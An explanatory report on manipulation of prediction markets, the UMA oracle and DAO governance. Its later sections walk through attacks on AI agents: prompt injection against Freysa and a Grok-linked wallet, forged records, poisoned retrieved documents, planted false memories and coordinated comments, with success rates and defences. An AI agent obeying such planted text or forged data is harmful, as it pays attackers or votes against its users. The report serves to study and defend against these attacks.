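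Dai and colleagues considered whether the late trades were hedges by professional traders who had sold the contracts and wanted protection against a rise in Bitcoin. Such traders would usually buy Bitcoin gradually as their exposure grew. They would also have little to hedge when one side was almost certain to win, yet late trades often overturned the result in those cases.

The strongest evidence came from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began using average prices. From August 14, the average for the five-minute contract covered 60 seconds. Suppose Bitcoin is $20 below its starting price ten seconds before the end. A trader who raised the price by $30 would change the winner under the old rule, but would raise the average by only $5 under the new one.

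| Measure | Feb 12 to Apr 8: single price | May 20 to Aug 6: single price | Aug 14 to Oct 31: 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in final ten-second imbalance since before the launch | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Size of that imbalance near even odds, compared with other periods | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| Favourites at 90% or more that lost after heavy trading against them | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
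| Favourites at 90% or more that lost in other periods | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Averaging would make late upsets rarer even if all the trading were honest. But it would not stop people from reacting to news, so the fact that the extra trading near even odds disappeared suggests that much of it had been aimed at the contract. The study found 921 suspected manipulators, who made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in such periods during the 79 days after. Any group chosen for past success would probably make less later, but such a large drop was unlikely.

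A longer contract also helps. In Dai and colleagues' model, orders arrive one at a time, and each comes from someone who knows Bitcoin's true value with probability π. When the number of orders before the final push, n, is even, a push can change the winner only if buys and sells have exactly cancelled out. The probability of this is:

C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²) / 4)^(n/2)

C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells among n orders. If π is 0.2, the probability that buys and sells are equal is 48% after 2 orders, 20% after 10 and 1% after 100. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits this pattern. It increased the final imbalance by only 7%, and the study detected no effect on Bitcoin's price.

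### How UMA settles a disputed bet

No exchange publishes a price for whether a ceasefire covers a particular militia. For questions like this, Polymarket uses UMA, a voting oracle run by holders of the UMA token. Polymarket's *Resolution* and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describe the process:

1. A proposer names the outcome and posts a bond, usually $750.
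2. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a new proposal. If that is disputed too, the question goes to UMA's token holders.
4. People submit evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Token holders vote over about 48 hours. They first submit sealed votes and then reveal them, and each token carries one vote.
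6. The winner of the dispute recovers their bond and half of the loser's. UMA fines holders who voted with the minority.

The bond alone won't always deter a false proposal. Suppose a proposer would gain $20,000 from a false answer that has a 5% chance of going undisputed. The expected gain is $1,000, while the expected loss of the bond is about $713. The system therefore depends on people who watch for errors and earn $375 for a successful dispute.

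Most disputed proposals are not obvious attempts at fraud. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in a verdict of "too early", meaning the proposer had acted before the rules allowed an answer. In August 2025, UMA restricted who could propose outcomes for Polymarket. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports an initial list of 37 addresses, including employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone.

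The restriction concentrated proposals among a few addresses. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that one address made 66% of the proposals under the new system in September 2025, and that the most active address made 45% in November. More than 99.7% of first proposals in these months matched the final result. A false proposal that nobody disputes becomes the final result and counts as a match, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The restriction did not change token holders' voting power.

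### Why voters may follow the largest holder

UMA's penalties build on an idea that Vitalik Buterin called SchellingCoin. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an obvious answer, and for a factual question the obvious answer is usually the truth. *Accord* (2026) sets out the basic version, in which a voter with h tokens gains δh for voting with the majority and loses δh for voting against it, where δ is a fixed rate.

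If the voter believes that an answer will win with probability p, the expected payoff from voting for it is:

δh × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above one half, whether or not the answer is true. A voter who knows the truth but expects a large holder to make a false answer win earns more by voting for it. Other voters who reason the same way will also vote for the false answer, making that expectation correct.

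*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. If the threshold is 65%, the top five voting together would need 36% of the remaining votes to reach it.

*SoK* supports secret ballots for this reason. Sealed votes stop people from seeing and copying each other's votes, but a large holder can still announce a position on Discord. Voters can also take their lead from UMA.rocks, a service that lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee. The Wall Street Journal reports that the service cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and that some traders use its position to predict the result.

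### A bribe that may cost nothing

Buterin also described the P + epsilon attack, which exploits rewards for agreement. Suppose voters receive a reward P if they vote with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε (epsilon), to anyone who votes for the false answer and loses. The table is adapted from *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024).

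| A voter's choice | Payoff if most others vote for the truth | Payoff if most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | P | 0 |
| False answer, without the bribe | 0 | P |
| False answer, with the bribe | P + ε | P |

With the bribe, voting for the false answer pays a voter more whichever answer wins. If all the voters follow this incentive, the false answer wins, the system pays them its usual rewards, and the attacker owes them nothing.

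Penalties raise the bribe an attacker must promise. In the SchellingCoin version, a voter with h tokens who switches to the losing side gives up a gain of δh and loses another δh, so the bribe has to exceed 2δh. If δ is 1%, the attacker would have to promise a voter with 1,000 tokens more than 20 tokens. The attacker still pays nothing if the false answer wins.

The attacker would have to convince voters that the bribe money was available, perhaps by locking it in a program that pays automatically. An attack that narrowly fails is expensive because the attacker owes bribes to almost half of the voters. Voters could cooperate to cause this, with a small majority voting for the truth and the others sharing the bribe with them. Holders might also refuse the bribe because a false result would reduce the value of their tokens. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach*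 classes the attack as theoretical. It still weakens the claim that UMA is safe as long as buying enough tokens to control it costs more than an attacker could gain, because a briber doesn't have to buy any.

### Voters with bets

UMA lets token holders vote on questions they have bet on. In an analysis published in May 2026, The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of the past year's active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

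The true number of conflicted disputes could be higher, since a voter can bet from an account that nobody has linked to them. But a conflict doesn't mean that a bet changed the result. Someone with few tokens is unlikely to decide the vote, so voting falsely would risk a penalty for almost no expected gain. For a holder with a tenth of the votes, the winnings from a large bet could easily exceed the penalty. The Journal's figures count disputes with any conflicted voter, so they don't measure how often a conflicted voter had enough votes to affect the result.

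A former member of the UMA.rocks committee, known as Scout, told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes he voted on. UMA.rocks had dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. He argued that voters with money at stake research a dispute properly, while others spend "five minutes max" on it. Betting may make voters do more research, but it also gives them a reason to look only for evidence that supports their bet.

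Risk Labs told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation at UMA, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote and that UMA spreads authority instead of giving it to one decision-maker. The 0.2% figure counts all contracts, including routine ones, while money and doubt tend to concentrate in the contentious ones. The claim about spreading authority is hard to reconcile with ten wallets casting most of the votes. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" in March and promised improvements.

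### Ambiguous questions

Many disputes would be difficult even with impartial voters. One trader in the Journal's article bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and holders of 87% of the UMA tokens in the vote said that this covered Hezbollah. The result doesn't show whether they reached that answer honestly or followed one another.

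*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar problem from June 2026. The United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine holders had half of the voting power. This concentration makes such a dispute easier to manipulate, but it doesn't make either reading of "permanent" false.

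Polymarket can publish clarifications while a market is open, though its rules forbid changing the question's basic intent. It has also overruled UMA on rare occasions. Both powers can correct a bad result, but they make Polymarket a central authority over a process it describes as decentralised.

The case that most resembles manipulation is a 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA voters settled it as "yes" in March, although Ukraine and the United States did not sign until April 30. Press reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder using three accounts. Polymarket said the result contradicted its clarification but refused refunds because, in its view, the market had not failed.

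*SoK* cites this market as an example of how voters may fear opposing large holders. The market is much stronger evidence of a wrong result than the Hezbollah vote, because the lack of an agreement was documented. Proving manipulation would also require evidence of the largest holder's motive, such as a bet on "yes", since a holder who merely expected others to choose "yes" would also have had a reason to vote for it.

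Polymarket has since begun replacing the software behind its markets. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), the new version can take results from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, and Polymarket planned to use it for new markets from November 2, 2026. Questions with clear data could then be settled without token votes. The upgrade wouldn't by itself change who votes at UMA or stop those voters from betting.

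### AI resolvers

An AI model has no tokens to protect and can answer in seconds, so several groups have tested models as judges of prediction markets. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a test in which Chainlink Labs asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to settle 1,660 Polymarket questions. GPT-4o answered 89.3% correctly. Of the answers people gave to UMA's oracle, 98.2% were correct, so the model's error rate was about six times as high.

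Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o was right on 99.7% of sports questions, so its score on the rest must have been below its 89.3% average. UMA's Truth Bot scored 99.3% on sports and asset prices, using data services to look up the prices. People are also least likely to disagree about sports and price questions.

Newer models would probably beat GPT-4o, but better general ability won't settle a question whose wording allows two answers. The overall scores are also a poor measure of performance on disputed markets, because disputes are a small share of the total. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) focuses on these harder cases, and warns that where voting power is concentrated or few people take part, a small group of token holders could determine the outcome.

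Developers have proposed ways to catch a model's mistakes. UMA suggested using AI agents to look for known types of error, such as a model inferring an answer instead of finding it in a source. Another company, Supra, proposed having several agents discuss a question before answering. But agents built on the same model may share the same mistake, and their agreement then adds little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* deliberately leaves attacks out of its discussion of accuracy, so none of these scores measures how a resolver would perform against someone trying to mislead it.

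### Treating a wrong report as fact

Unlike a program on the blockchain, people and AI models can check an oracle's report against other sources, but they may see no reason to. Suppose a DAO's treasury holds 10 million tokens worth 10 cents each, and a trader briefly pushes the reported price to $1. An AI delegate using that price would calculate that a $500,000 request costs 5% of the treasury, when it really costs half. The delegate's arithmetic would be correct, and its explanation would probably sound sensible.

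False results can last much longer than false prices. Anyone who later consults the minerals market may conclude that Ukraine had agreed to the deal by March 2025. If a developer trains a forecasting model on past markets, the false result becomes a mislabelled training example, so manipulating the oracle also poisons the model's training data. One such error would probably have little effect.

A second source helps only if it is independent. Several websites may repeat one oracle's figure, and a model could treat that repetition as confirmation. When a market is disputed, the record of proposals and challenges is a better warning sign, but a model that receives only the final "yes" or "no" does not have that record.

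## Text planted to steer an AI delegate

A false price gives an AI delegate a wrong number, but planted text can do more damage because it may change the task the model carries out. Anyone can write a forum post, and in many DAOs a small token holding is enough to submit a proposal. A delegate has to read both posts and proposals to be useful.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary software mostly keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles, so a comment stored in a database doesn't change the program that stores it. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text, called the context. The context may contain the developer's instructions, the user's request, a proposal and a hundred forum comments, and all of it influences what the model writes next.

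Developers often put markers around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but doesn't rule it out. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the model still processes the whole context as a single sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI delegate follows as an instruction. The text can be in a proposal, in a document that the delegate later finds by search, or in the delegate's stored memory. An attacker can also mislead a delegate without hidden instructions, by supplying false evidence or posting many coordinated comments.

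### Instructions in proposals and posts

Freysa, a public game that began in November 2024, was an early test of whether an AI model could guard money. Players paid a fee to send messages to a model that controlled a prize fund and was instructed never to release it. The player who sent the 482nd message won about $47,000 by getting the model to treat its payment function as one for receiving money. Freysa's players could message the model directly, whereas someone attacking a DAO's AI delegate usually has to plant text where the model will read it.

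Vitalik Buterin warned in September 2025 that if an AI model allocated funding, people would plant demands for all the money in as many places as they could, along with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its rules. His warning followed a demonstration in which a calendar invitation led ChatGPT to leak a user's private emails. He preferred to let competing models make the judgements, with human juries checking them.

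Buterin's warning is mainly about incentives. Every applicant for funding has a reason to try, and loses almost nothing if the attempt fails. If 200 applicants each made one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts on the same model would not be independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. But a success rate for attacks that looks small in a laboratory can still be too high for a public funding round.

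In May 2026, an attacker used planted text to take 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Grok is the AI model that answers questions on the social network X. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it.

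The attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot carried out the reply as a payment order. The attacker didn't need to steal a private key. Translating a message and accepting orders from a wallet's owner are harmless on their own, but together they let a stranger spend Grok's money, because anyone could get Grok to publish text.

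A membership token had given the wallet wider transfer rights. CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token in the wallet, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker reportedly sent it. Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok's replies. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, it failed to carry that block over to the latest version of its agent. Bankr restored the block after the theft, and about 80% of the money was returned.

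The cause of a second theft that month remains uncertain. On May 19, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, suspected another attack through Grok and Bankr's bot. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested stolen private keys. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) shows that Yu was quoting a reply from Bankr's own bot account. That reply may have been automated rather than based on an investigation.

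### Forged records

An attacker can forge the data a model relies on without changing its task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection. An agent's software typically gives the model a list of records, each with an author, a date and some text. The software fills in the author's name, so the model has good reason to trust it, but the author can write anything in the text. The attacker writes a comment that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a trusted person's name on the second. Ordinary software reads this as one comment, but the model may read it as two.

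In a DAO, an unknown account could post a comment that appears to contain a second comment, in which the DAO's auditor approves a proposal. A delegate told to rely on the auditor's opinion would then be wrong even though it was following its user's wishes. Choi and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google), though they did not test governance. A public comment disguised as advice from a project's maintainer led these agents to run an attacker's commands. The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing.

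They also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in the second half of 2025. Forged records misled the models in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33% to 100% of tests on simplified web pages. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, accepted forged JSON records in at least 36% of tests even when the punctuation was wrong.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 as an agent in simulated email, banking and other office tasks. It followed only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions, but 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded. The planted instructions came from an existing public test, so the low figure may not hold against an attacker who writes new ones. The contrast still shows that a model can learn to ignore planted instructions without learning which data to trust.

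Attackers don't always need to forge anything. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent may carry out exactly the steps its user intended but take one value, such as the account number for a transfer, from text an attacker wrote. An agent that drafts a DAO's payments could pay the correct contractor's invoice to an address supplied by the attacker.

### Poisoned documents found by search

Many agents search a collection of documents and add the best matches to their context. Retrieval poisoning means planting a document in that collection so that the agent finds it later. Event Horizon's voting agents were exposed to this kind of attack because they retrieved forum posts.

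Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied what an agent does once it has found such a document. Their agent looked for ways to exploit software flaws, using 8,651 articles by security researchers. They added articles that looked genuine and gave the model no instructions, but contained a false technical claim, such as a protection that did not exist. Each planted article took 30 to 60 minutes to write, and one could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

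The agent's response depended largely on whether it could check the claim. Running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it rejected false claims about three well-documented flaws. It couldn't observe how software with newly discovered flaws behaved while running, and it accepted all seven claims about that behaviour. Another new claim, about the database Redis, had fooled an earlier model, but Opus 4.6 knew enough about Redis to reject it.

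Park and colleagues sort claims into three groups on this basis. The examples below from funding proposals are illustrations and were not part of their tests.

| How the agent could check the claim | Example in a funding proposal | Result in the security tests |
|---|---|---|
| From material it already has | The payment is 50,000 tokens, when the attached code sends 500,000 | Almost always rejected |
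| From the model's general knowledge | Ethereum charges nothing for transactions | Depended on the model |
| Neither | The team finished last year's work on time | Almost always accepted |

Claims in the last row are common in funding proposals, and a contractor may be the only person who has written about its own work. A better model would not solve this, because it still wouldn't have the evidence.

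The match between groups and results is weaker evidence than it looks, because Park and colleagues assigned the real software flaws to groups partly by whether the agent accepted the claims. They also withheld correct articles in some tests, to reproduce situations where only the attacker's version is available. The study gives good evidence that contrary information protects an agent, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to predict which lies will work.

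In five test cases where the agent could fall back on the program's source code, acceptance fell from 100% to roughly zero when the agent was told to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. Retrieving several documents also helped when a correct one existed. Neither method supplies missing evidence. An attacker could also publish several articles that agree with one another, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

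### False memories

Some agents save past conversations and add them to the context when a similar task comes up. An attacker who gets a false entry into this memory can influence decisions made long after the original text is no longer in view. In a personal delegate's memory, a single invented preference could affect every later vote on the same subject.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested planted text on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total. The researchers first replied to an agent's post on X with a request for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, both on a test network and with real money on Ethereum. Marking outside text as data and warning the model about it stopped this simple attack.

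The researchers then sent a message on Discord that contained an invented earlier conversation, followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. ElizaOS shares its memory between users and platforms, so when someone later asked on X for a transfer, the agent retrieved the invented conversation and sent the tokens to the attacker. This test used a network where tokens have no value.

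Patlan and colleagues built a set of simulated blockchain tasks to measure how often such attacks work. One part covered DAOs and NFTs (tokens that represent unique items), with 32 tasks and 124 attack tests for each model. In one example, the user asked the agent to change a vote to abstain, while the attacker wanted it to support a different proposal and claimed the user had already approved the change. The table gives the share of these attacks that succeeded.

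| Model | Planted text, no warning | Planted text, security warning | False memory, no warning | False memory, security warning | False memory, told to ask the user first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 70% | 15% | 77% | 65% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6% | 5% | 78% | 31% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 40% | 87% | 78% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 60% | 85% | 85% | 89% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed planted text, but it acted on false memories in 78% of the tests that included no warning. Patlan and colleagues suggest that a false memory blends into a history the model has learned to treat as reliable. They placed the memories directly in the model's input, so the figures measure the effect of a planted memory, not how often an attacker would manage to plant one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

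Further training was a much stronger defence. The team fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, on thousands of blockchain and other tasks, some with false memories added. This cut the success rate of attacks on one-step tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. It had trained on the kind of attack it later faced, so the result may not extend to longer tasks or new methods of attack.

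*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes an attack similar to the one on memory, but aimed at an agent's saved plan, the list of steps it still has to carry out.

### Misleading evidence and coordinated comments

A delegate can go wrong even when it treats every comment as data rather than instructions. Some governance tools, such as DAO-AI and Cybergov, use public discussion as an input. Suppose three of a proposal's 12 comments are favourable. An attacker who adds 20 favourable comments from false accounts raises the favourable share from 25% to 72%. If the delegate gives any weight to apparent support, the false comments affect its recommendation, even though none contains an order or a forged record.

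Patlan and colleagues describe, but did not test, a similar risk for trading agents, where fake accounts on X and Discord praise a token until the agent buys it at an inflated price. Choi and colleagues cite work in which applicants hid invented experience in their CVs to influence AI screening. This is closer to what a DAO would face when it uses a model to rank funding applications.

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examined how planted text can affect group decisions. One chapter uses data from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom in which an AI model wrote statements meant to reflect what participants agreed on. Gudiño-Rosero simulated participants who planted text to promote one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. The effect varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument, and models trained to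 reason about participants' positions were less affected.

Coordinated comments are difficult to stop because a delegate is supposed to respond to good arguments and real support. Twenty comments from an organised campaign by 20 members are legitimate, but the same comments from one person are a Sybil attack, and the text may not reveal who wrote them. Misleading proposals cause a similar problem, as when BonkDAO's attacker surrounded a transfer of the treasury with talk of reform.

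### Separating instructions from data

Choi and colleagues tested existing defences and one of their own against data injection. The results are for GPT-5.2, which had already been trained to resist planted instructions.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | A classifier scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
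| Output check | Another model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | The agent plans its steps before it reads outside text | 40.7% |
| Random field names | The software adds an unpredictable code to labels such as "author" | 28.7% |
| Quarantined reader | One model reads outside text and another chooses the actions | 25.0% |
| Action limits | Written rules restrict what the agent may do with its tools | 22.2% |
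| Strict data tracking | The software records where each value came from and limits its use | 0% |

Most of these defences look for a change in the agent's task. Data injection leaves the task unchanged, so the input filter caught none of the 108 attacks. Strict data tracking stopped them all, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. A less strict version let 23.1% of attacks through, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a programming error.

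Random field names have little effect on ordinary tasks, and the agent still completed 83.3% of them. They fail when the agent has to count or add up a whole list, because the agent may include a fake entry with the wrong code. A delegate that tallies supportive comments would be vulnerable to this. The software could do the counting and give the model only the total, though false accounts would still distort that total.

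### Restricting what the agent can do

Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved payment addresses. Such a list would have stopped their attacks on ElizaOS, as long as the attacker couldn't change it. It is inconvenient for a trader who often pays new addresses, but less so for the many DAOs that pay the same contractors for months.

Such limits protect a voting delegate less well than they protect a wallet. A delegate that can only vote cannot send money to an attacker, but its vote may be what the attacker wants. The possible damage then depends on the delegate's voting power. When Arbitrum's members cut Event Horizon's delegation, they also reduced what anyone could gain by misleading its agents.

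### Checking a proposal's code against its description

A proposal usually has a written description and code that the blockchain will run. Voters read the description, but only the code has any effect. In July 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to the YAM DAO with a description copied from an earlier proposal about returning rewards. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) shows that the code transferred control of the DAO to the attacker, with $3.1 million at stake.

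A more recent case concerns Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn* describes a proposal that claimed to introduce new fees. A security researcher alleged that it would replace key addresses with lookalikes, including one that matched the first 15 characters of the address holding $23 million of the DAO's tokens. A person or a language model might miss that substitution, but a program that compares whole addresses would catch it.

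*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch among the risks AI tools can detect. Software can first run the proposal's code on a copy of the blockchain and list every payment and change of control. A model can then compare that list with the proposal's description. This gives the delegate evidence not written by the proposer. Park and colleagues' agents lacked such evidence when they accepted false claims.

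Checking a proposal's description against its code has limits. The Tornado Cash proposal pointed to a program whose source code nobody had published for verification, and L2BEAT's researchers treated that alone as a warning sign. In 2023, an attacker took over the same DAO by replacing an approved proposal's program after the vote, so the software would also need to repeat the check just before execution. A proposal that openly overpays a contractor will still pass the check, because its description and code agree.

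### Asking a person to confirm

Human confirmation works only if the person sees accurate information. When Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, asked for permission to click, the request didn't identify the button. In Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, the coding agents' explanations were based on the forged records and made a harmful action look safe. A better confirmation message would take the recipient, amount and vote directly from the transaction instead of the model's summary.

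Telling a model to ask before acting is also a weaker defence than software that makes it wait. In Patlan and colleagues' DAO and NFT tests, false memories still succeeded at least 60% of the time against models given that instruction. With it, GPT-4o completed only 12 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from all 32 under its default instructions, probably because it often stopped to ask and nobody was there to answer.

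Frequent approval requests would defeat the purpose of a delegate. A user who approves 50 routine votes without reading them will probably approve the next one without reading it too. It makes more sense for the delegate to ask only about large payments, changes to the voting rules and decisions that depend on something the model cannot check.

Park and colleagues recommend that an agent seek more evidence or human review when its decision rests mainly on one unverifiable claim. If no person responds in time, a voting delegate can abstain, as Cybergov does by default. But where abstentions don't count towards the quorum, an attacker could block a good proposal by planting text that raises enough doubt to make the delegates abstain.

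## How a skewed input becomes an AI-assisted decision

A planted comment or a false price affects a DAO only if it changes enough votes. DAO-AI, which recommends votes on past proposals, is the best-documented example of how an AI delegate turns such inputs into a decision. Capponi and colleagues tested it on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. About half came from Balancer and Aura Finance, and many dealt with routine settings.

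### One proposal's path through DAO-AI

DAO-AI starts from a proposal's web address on Snapshot. Four programs then gather evidence:

1. A proposal program fetches the title, text, voting options and individual votes.
2. A forum program scores how far the discussion supports the proposal and how positive its tone is, each on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. A voting program works out which option led at each stage and whether support arrived gradually or in a burst.
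4. A market program measures changes in the token's price and in the value of the assets people have deposited.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives this evidence along with similar past proposals. Its instructions are to choose the option that will do the most for the organisation's long-term growth and to use the running tally "only as a data point". It returns one option and a written justification.

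Suppose a proposal would pay a contractor $500,000. Opponents hold 5 million votes and ordinary supporters hold 4 million, but a whale allied with the contractor casts 6 million votes in favour on the first morning. "Yes" then leads from start to finish, because the whale alone has more votes than the opponents. The model is instructed to assess whether the voting pattern indicates a stable consensus, and this pattern would look stable even though a single holder produced it.

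DAO-AI's spike index, which divides the largest single jump in votes by the winning option's total, could expose the whale. Here the index is 6 million / 10 million = 0.6. But the whale could hide the source of the votes by splitting the tokens among 20 accounts that vote at different times. The total voting weight would stay the same, but each account would add only 300,000 votes, and the index would fall to 0.03 if nobody else cast a larger vote.

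Accounts with almost no tokens could distort another measure, the lead ratio. The lead ratio is the share of votes in each quarter of the voting period that were cast while a given option was ahead. If 10 votes in a quarter are cast while "yes" leads and 10 while "no" leads, the ratio for "yes" is 50%. An attacker who adds 80 tiny votes while "yes" is ahead raises it to 90%.

| Feed | What a whale could alter | What a group of false accounts could alter |
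|---|---|---|
| Proposal text | Can easily meet any token requirement and submit a proposal | Little, since one account is enough to submit it |
| Forum support and tone | Can pay people to comment | Can post comments that look like wide support |
| Voting pattern | Can create an early and lasting lead | Can disguise a whale's votes or inflate the lead ratio |
| Price and deposits | Can trade, deposit or withdraw for several days | Little without money |
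| Similar past proposals | Can decide earlier votes and influence the prices that followed | Can distort the discussion of earlier proposals |

One comparison by Capponi and colleagues gives a rough idea of which feeds matter, although they did not test manipulated inputs. They ran DAO-AI once with only the information available when each proposal appeared, and again with the information available at the end of voting. The later information changed its choice on 134 proposals, or 4%. The share of its choices that matched the actual results rose from 91.68% to 92.45%, a net gain of about 26 proposals.

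The proposal's own text and history therefore determined most recommendations, which is a problem because the proposer writes the text. The comparison doesn't show that the other feeds are safe. Most of these votes were one-sided, so the later evidence usually supported the same recommendation as the proposal, but an attacker would choose a case where it didn't.

### Agreement with the winning side

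To judge DAO-AI, Capponi and colleagues calculate three shares for each proposal:

S = tokens cast for the winning option / all tokens cast

A = tokens cast for the AI's option / all tokens cast

H = voters who chose the AI's option / all voters

Each human voter also gets two scores. The token-weighted score is the share of the voter's cast tokens that went to winning options, across all the proposals they voted on. The unweighted score is the share of those proposals on which they chose the winning option. By the study's test, DAO-AI matches collective decisions better than a typical voter if its average A is above the median token-weighted score and its average H is above the median unweighted score.

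This comparison is uneven. If a voter and DAO-AI both choose the winner in ten votes that each end 60 to 40, the voter scores 100% and DAO-AI scores 60%. The published results also don't follow the test exactly. They compare medians with medians (0.99 for DAO-AI and 0.96 for humans) and averages with averages (0.912 and 0.908). If the human median in the test is 0.96, DAO-AI fails with its average of 0.912.

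The headline result is simpler. DAO-AI's choice matched the final outcome on 92.5% of proposals, while the average human voter's did so 76.6% of the time. A breakdown by type of proposal makes the gap look much smaller:

| Type of proposal | Number | Humans matched the result | DAO-AI matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
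| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The human figures average about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, which leaves DAO-AI only 4 points ahead. Many of the votes were also easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the tokens on average. A rule of approving every proposed change might have done nearly as well, but the study doesn't compare DAO-AI with such a rule.

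Close votes are a harder test. DAO-AI matched the result in 54.2% of the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60% of the tokens. Among the 118 of these with two options, it matched 58.1%, which is not clearly better than chance in a sample of that size. Winners across the 156 proposals averaged only 37.4% of the tokens, which is oddly low when most of the votes had two options. Abstentions, missed quorums or missing data may have affected that figure.

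Even a perfect match would not prove that DAO-AI gives good advice. A whale's preferred option tends to win, so a model that picks the winning option tends to pick the whale's. In the contractor example, A would be 67% if DAO-AI recommended the payment and 33% if it opposed it. A model that had recommended the proposal to empty BonkDAO's treasury would have matched the result, with an A of 99.9%.

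On the close votes, however, DAO-AI's choice had the support of 66.8% of voters and 45.3% of tokens, so it sided more often with the side that had more voters than with the side that had more tokens. This tendency would be a weakness in a DAO with many false accounts.

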